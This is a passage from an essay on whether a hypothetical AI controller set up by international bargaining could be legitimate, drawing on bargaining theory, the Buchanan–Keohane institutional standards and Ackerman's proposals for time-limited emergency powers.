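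A's position is different because it could manage without the controller and has less to lose from a breakdown. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, shows that much depends on whether both sides can refuse. In his model, two players divide a new unit of surplus in every period. Each can stay flexible or pay a small cost to commit to a demand of at least half. If their demands are incompatible, they lose that period's surplus. If both stay flexible, they repeat their most recent division.

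Accepting an unfair deal is dangerous in this model because the deal becomes a precedent. Yet Pei proves that when the players are patient and lose little by committing to a demand, there are equilibria in which both demand exactly half in almost every period. If past deals had no effect on the default, neither player would ever commit to anything less than the whole surplus. So letting each agreement set the next default can encourage moderate demands.

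This result is hopeful for two equals, but it doesn't show that real players would find these equilibria. It also depends on each player being able to destroy the whole surplus, which C could not do if A and B could run the controller without C.

The founders could help C keep its ability to refuse by paying for it to maintain its own waterworks and train its own engineers, even if this looked wasteful while the controller was working well. davidad's 2024 thesis calls for a backup policy with stronger safety guarantees to take over when the main policy fails a check. The founders could use a similar backup to keep essential services running while the parties negotiated. It should do little else, because a group that liked the old terms would have a reason to delay if the whole policy continued automatically.

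### The second-best defence

Supporters of a flawed bargain can argue that it is better than any available alternative. If an AI race is likely to end in catastrophe, there may be no time to agree on a perfect list of parties or a just baseline. A bargain that included most people and protected the rest could then have a better claim to legitimacy than one company acting alone, even if it didn't satisfy all five premises of the argument from bargaining to legitimacy.

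Buchanan and Keohane offer a way to test this defence. They wanted a standard for bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council that was less demanding than global democracy but more demanding than the consent of governments. They don't require every state's consent, because that would give tyrannies a veto, but they do presume that an institution is illegitimate without the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. They also consider its treatment of human rights, its benefits, its integrity and its openness to criticism.

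An institution meets Buchanan and Keohane's test of minimal moral acceptability if it doesn't persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security, subsistence and freedom from slavery. A floor that covered everyone and included basic needs would do much to meet this test. But Buchanan and Keohane also warn against "duty dumping", holding an institution responsible for a problem just because it has the resources to solve it. A controller that only blocked dangerous training runs would not become illegitimate by failing to end hunger.

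Under the test of comparative benefit, an institution must provide something that people could not otherwise get. A feasible alternative with much greater benefits counts against it, unless switching would cost too much. But once C has closed its waterworks and depends on the controller, switching is expensive, so the controller could pass this test partly because people had lost their other options.

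An institution has integrity if it follows its own procedures and pursues its declared goals. In the 1990s, the International Monetary Fund failed in this respect by relaxing its lending conditions for countries with powerful patrons. The controller's operators might find it harder to make such exceptions in secret if the proofs covered everything the controller did and outsiders could check them.

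Openness to criticism is the most demanding test for a bargained controller. Buchanan and Keohane note that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to its largest donors. Outsiders must also be able to challenge who holds the institution to account and whose interests count. For the controller, outsiders would need a way to contest the list of parties and the weights, as well as the policy. They would also need independent experts to explain the evidence. If the operators refused to release the evidence, people could reasonably assume the worst, as they would about a used-car seller who won't allow an inspection.

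Buchanan and Keohane accept that an institution can fail one or two of their substantive tests (rights, benefits and integrity) and still be legitimate in extraordinary circumstances. There must be no feasible alternative, the situation without the institution must be bad enough, and the institution must have the means and the will to correct its faults. A bargain with a poor baseline might qualify if the parties had firm plans to revise it, but probably not if changing its weights required a unanimous vote.

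However, they designed this standard for institutions that generally do not use force, and they say a stricter account of legitimacy might suit states. A controller able to shut down a country's data centres would be closer to a state in this respect, so meeting their standard would be the minimum, and the case for a stricter one would grow with the controller's power.

### Comparison with the alternatives

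| Option | Basic rights | Benefits | Integrity | Openness to criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargained controller | Protected if the floor covers everyone | Possibly very large, but nobody has built one | Proofs could expose exceptions | Depends on whether outsiders can challenge the parties and weights |
| One company's published rules | Depends on the company and the law | Already in use, but only for its own models | The company can rewrite its rules | Outsiders can comment, but the company decides |
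| One legislature's decision | Courts can protect people within its territory | Binds many companies, but not every developer abroad | Courts and journalists can check enforcement | Citizens can vote legislators out, but foreigners cannot |
| No deployment | No violations by a controller | None, and the race may continue | Does not apply | Leaves the choice open unless a catastrophe occurs |

As of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for their models and have consulted members of the public about them, but the companies keep the final say. A controller whose goals were set by bargaining would give outsiders more influence if they had a real part in the bargaining. But a company's rules need less justification than a worldwide controller does, because users can switch to another model.

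A legislature has better authority over its own citizens than a new coalition would. The European Union's AI Act also applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in Europe, so one legislature can influence developers elsewhere. But a legislature can't bind a laboratory that stays out of its market, and it isn't accountable to people abroad. A bargain that included those people could be more legitimate for decisions that affect the whole world.

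Not deploying the controller is the current situation, since nobody has built it. It avoids the risk of a bad bargain and lets people reconsider later. But if the danger is as great as the controller's supporters believe, waiting also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, as A's race does on B and C.

The second-best defence faces a difficulty because a bargained controller, like a treaty, would need international agreement. The prospect of such agreement is fading, which is one of Ammann's reasons for redirecting the ARIA programme. That makes the alternatives look worse, because a treaty is harder to obtain. But if the major powers won't sign a treaty, they probably won't submit their goals to a common solver either. A smaller coalition could go ahead without them, but it would be imposing its bargain on everyone outside, which would greatly weaken its claim to be more legitimate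 than a single government.

The people who declare the emergency may also benefit from it. If A's experts estimate the risk of catastrophe at 50% and C's put it at 5%, A and C will disagree about how much unfairness is worth accepting. The coalition would need an estimate from experts it could neither appoint nor dismiss. Even a high estimate would justify only the powers needed to reduce the danger. It would justify a controller that blocked dangerous training, but not one that also divided the world's resources on A's terms.

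### Emergency powers and sunset clauses

Critics can object that emergencies often become an excuse for lasting power. Ackerman (2004) notes in *The Emergency Constitution* that Israel had been under an official state of emergency since its creation in 1948. By the time he wrote, Israeli law limited each declaration to a year, but parliament could renew it indefinitely by a simple majority. A controller with a short time limit could likewise become permanent if the groups that benefited from it always had enough votes to renew it.

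The usual reply is to add a sunset clause, under which a power ends on a fixed date. The Roman Republic had a very strict one. In a crisis, either or both of its chief magistrates could appoint a dictator, but neither could appoint himself. The dictator served for no more than six months, could not renew his term and depended on the Senate for money. Ackerman reports that Rome had about ninety dictators over three centuries and that none broke the time limit.

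The later history is less encouraging. In 82 BC the general Sulla revived the dictatorship without a time limit, and in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. Both men had loyal armies, so nobody could enforce the old time limit. A controller trained to ignore everything after its deadline would have no similar reason to stay in power. But the people who profited from it might want to keep it, and they could vote to renew it or start an identical one the next day.

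A ban on renewal would also be hard to apply to AI. Rome's emergencies were mostly wars and riots that a dictator might end within six months, whereas davidad hoped, in a 2024 thesis, to make superhuman AI agents safe to use in less than 15 years. If the controller had to stop for good after six months, the danger might return immediately.

Ackerman, who was writing about terrorism, proposes something between banning emergency powers and letting them be renewed easily. The government could act alone for a week or two, after which it would need the approval of a majority in the legislature. That approval would last two or three months. Extending the powers for another two months would require 60% of the votes, the two months after that 70%, and every later renewal 80%. The legislature would have to debate publicly before each vote whether the emergency was still real, and opponents whose numbers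 were growing could end the powers while still a minority.

If A, B and C had equal weights, two of them could renew the controller at the first two votes, but from the third vote on, all three would have to agree. C could then refuse to continue until the others corrected the baseline. But with population weights, C's persecuted minority makes up only 18% of the people, so it could not block renewal even at the 80% stage.

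The rising threshold also gives more power to anyone willing to risk a catastrophe. From the third vote onwards, A could threaten to let the controller lapse unless the others gave it a larger share. The founders could reduce this danger by separating the two parts of the policy, so that if a renewal failed, the controller would stop dividing resources but keep blocking the most dangerous training runs for a short, fixed period. A could then delay the gains from a new bargain, but it could not immediately threaten B and C with a return to the race.
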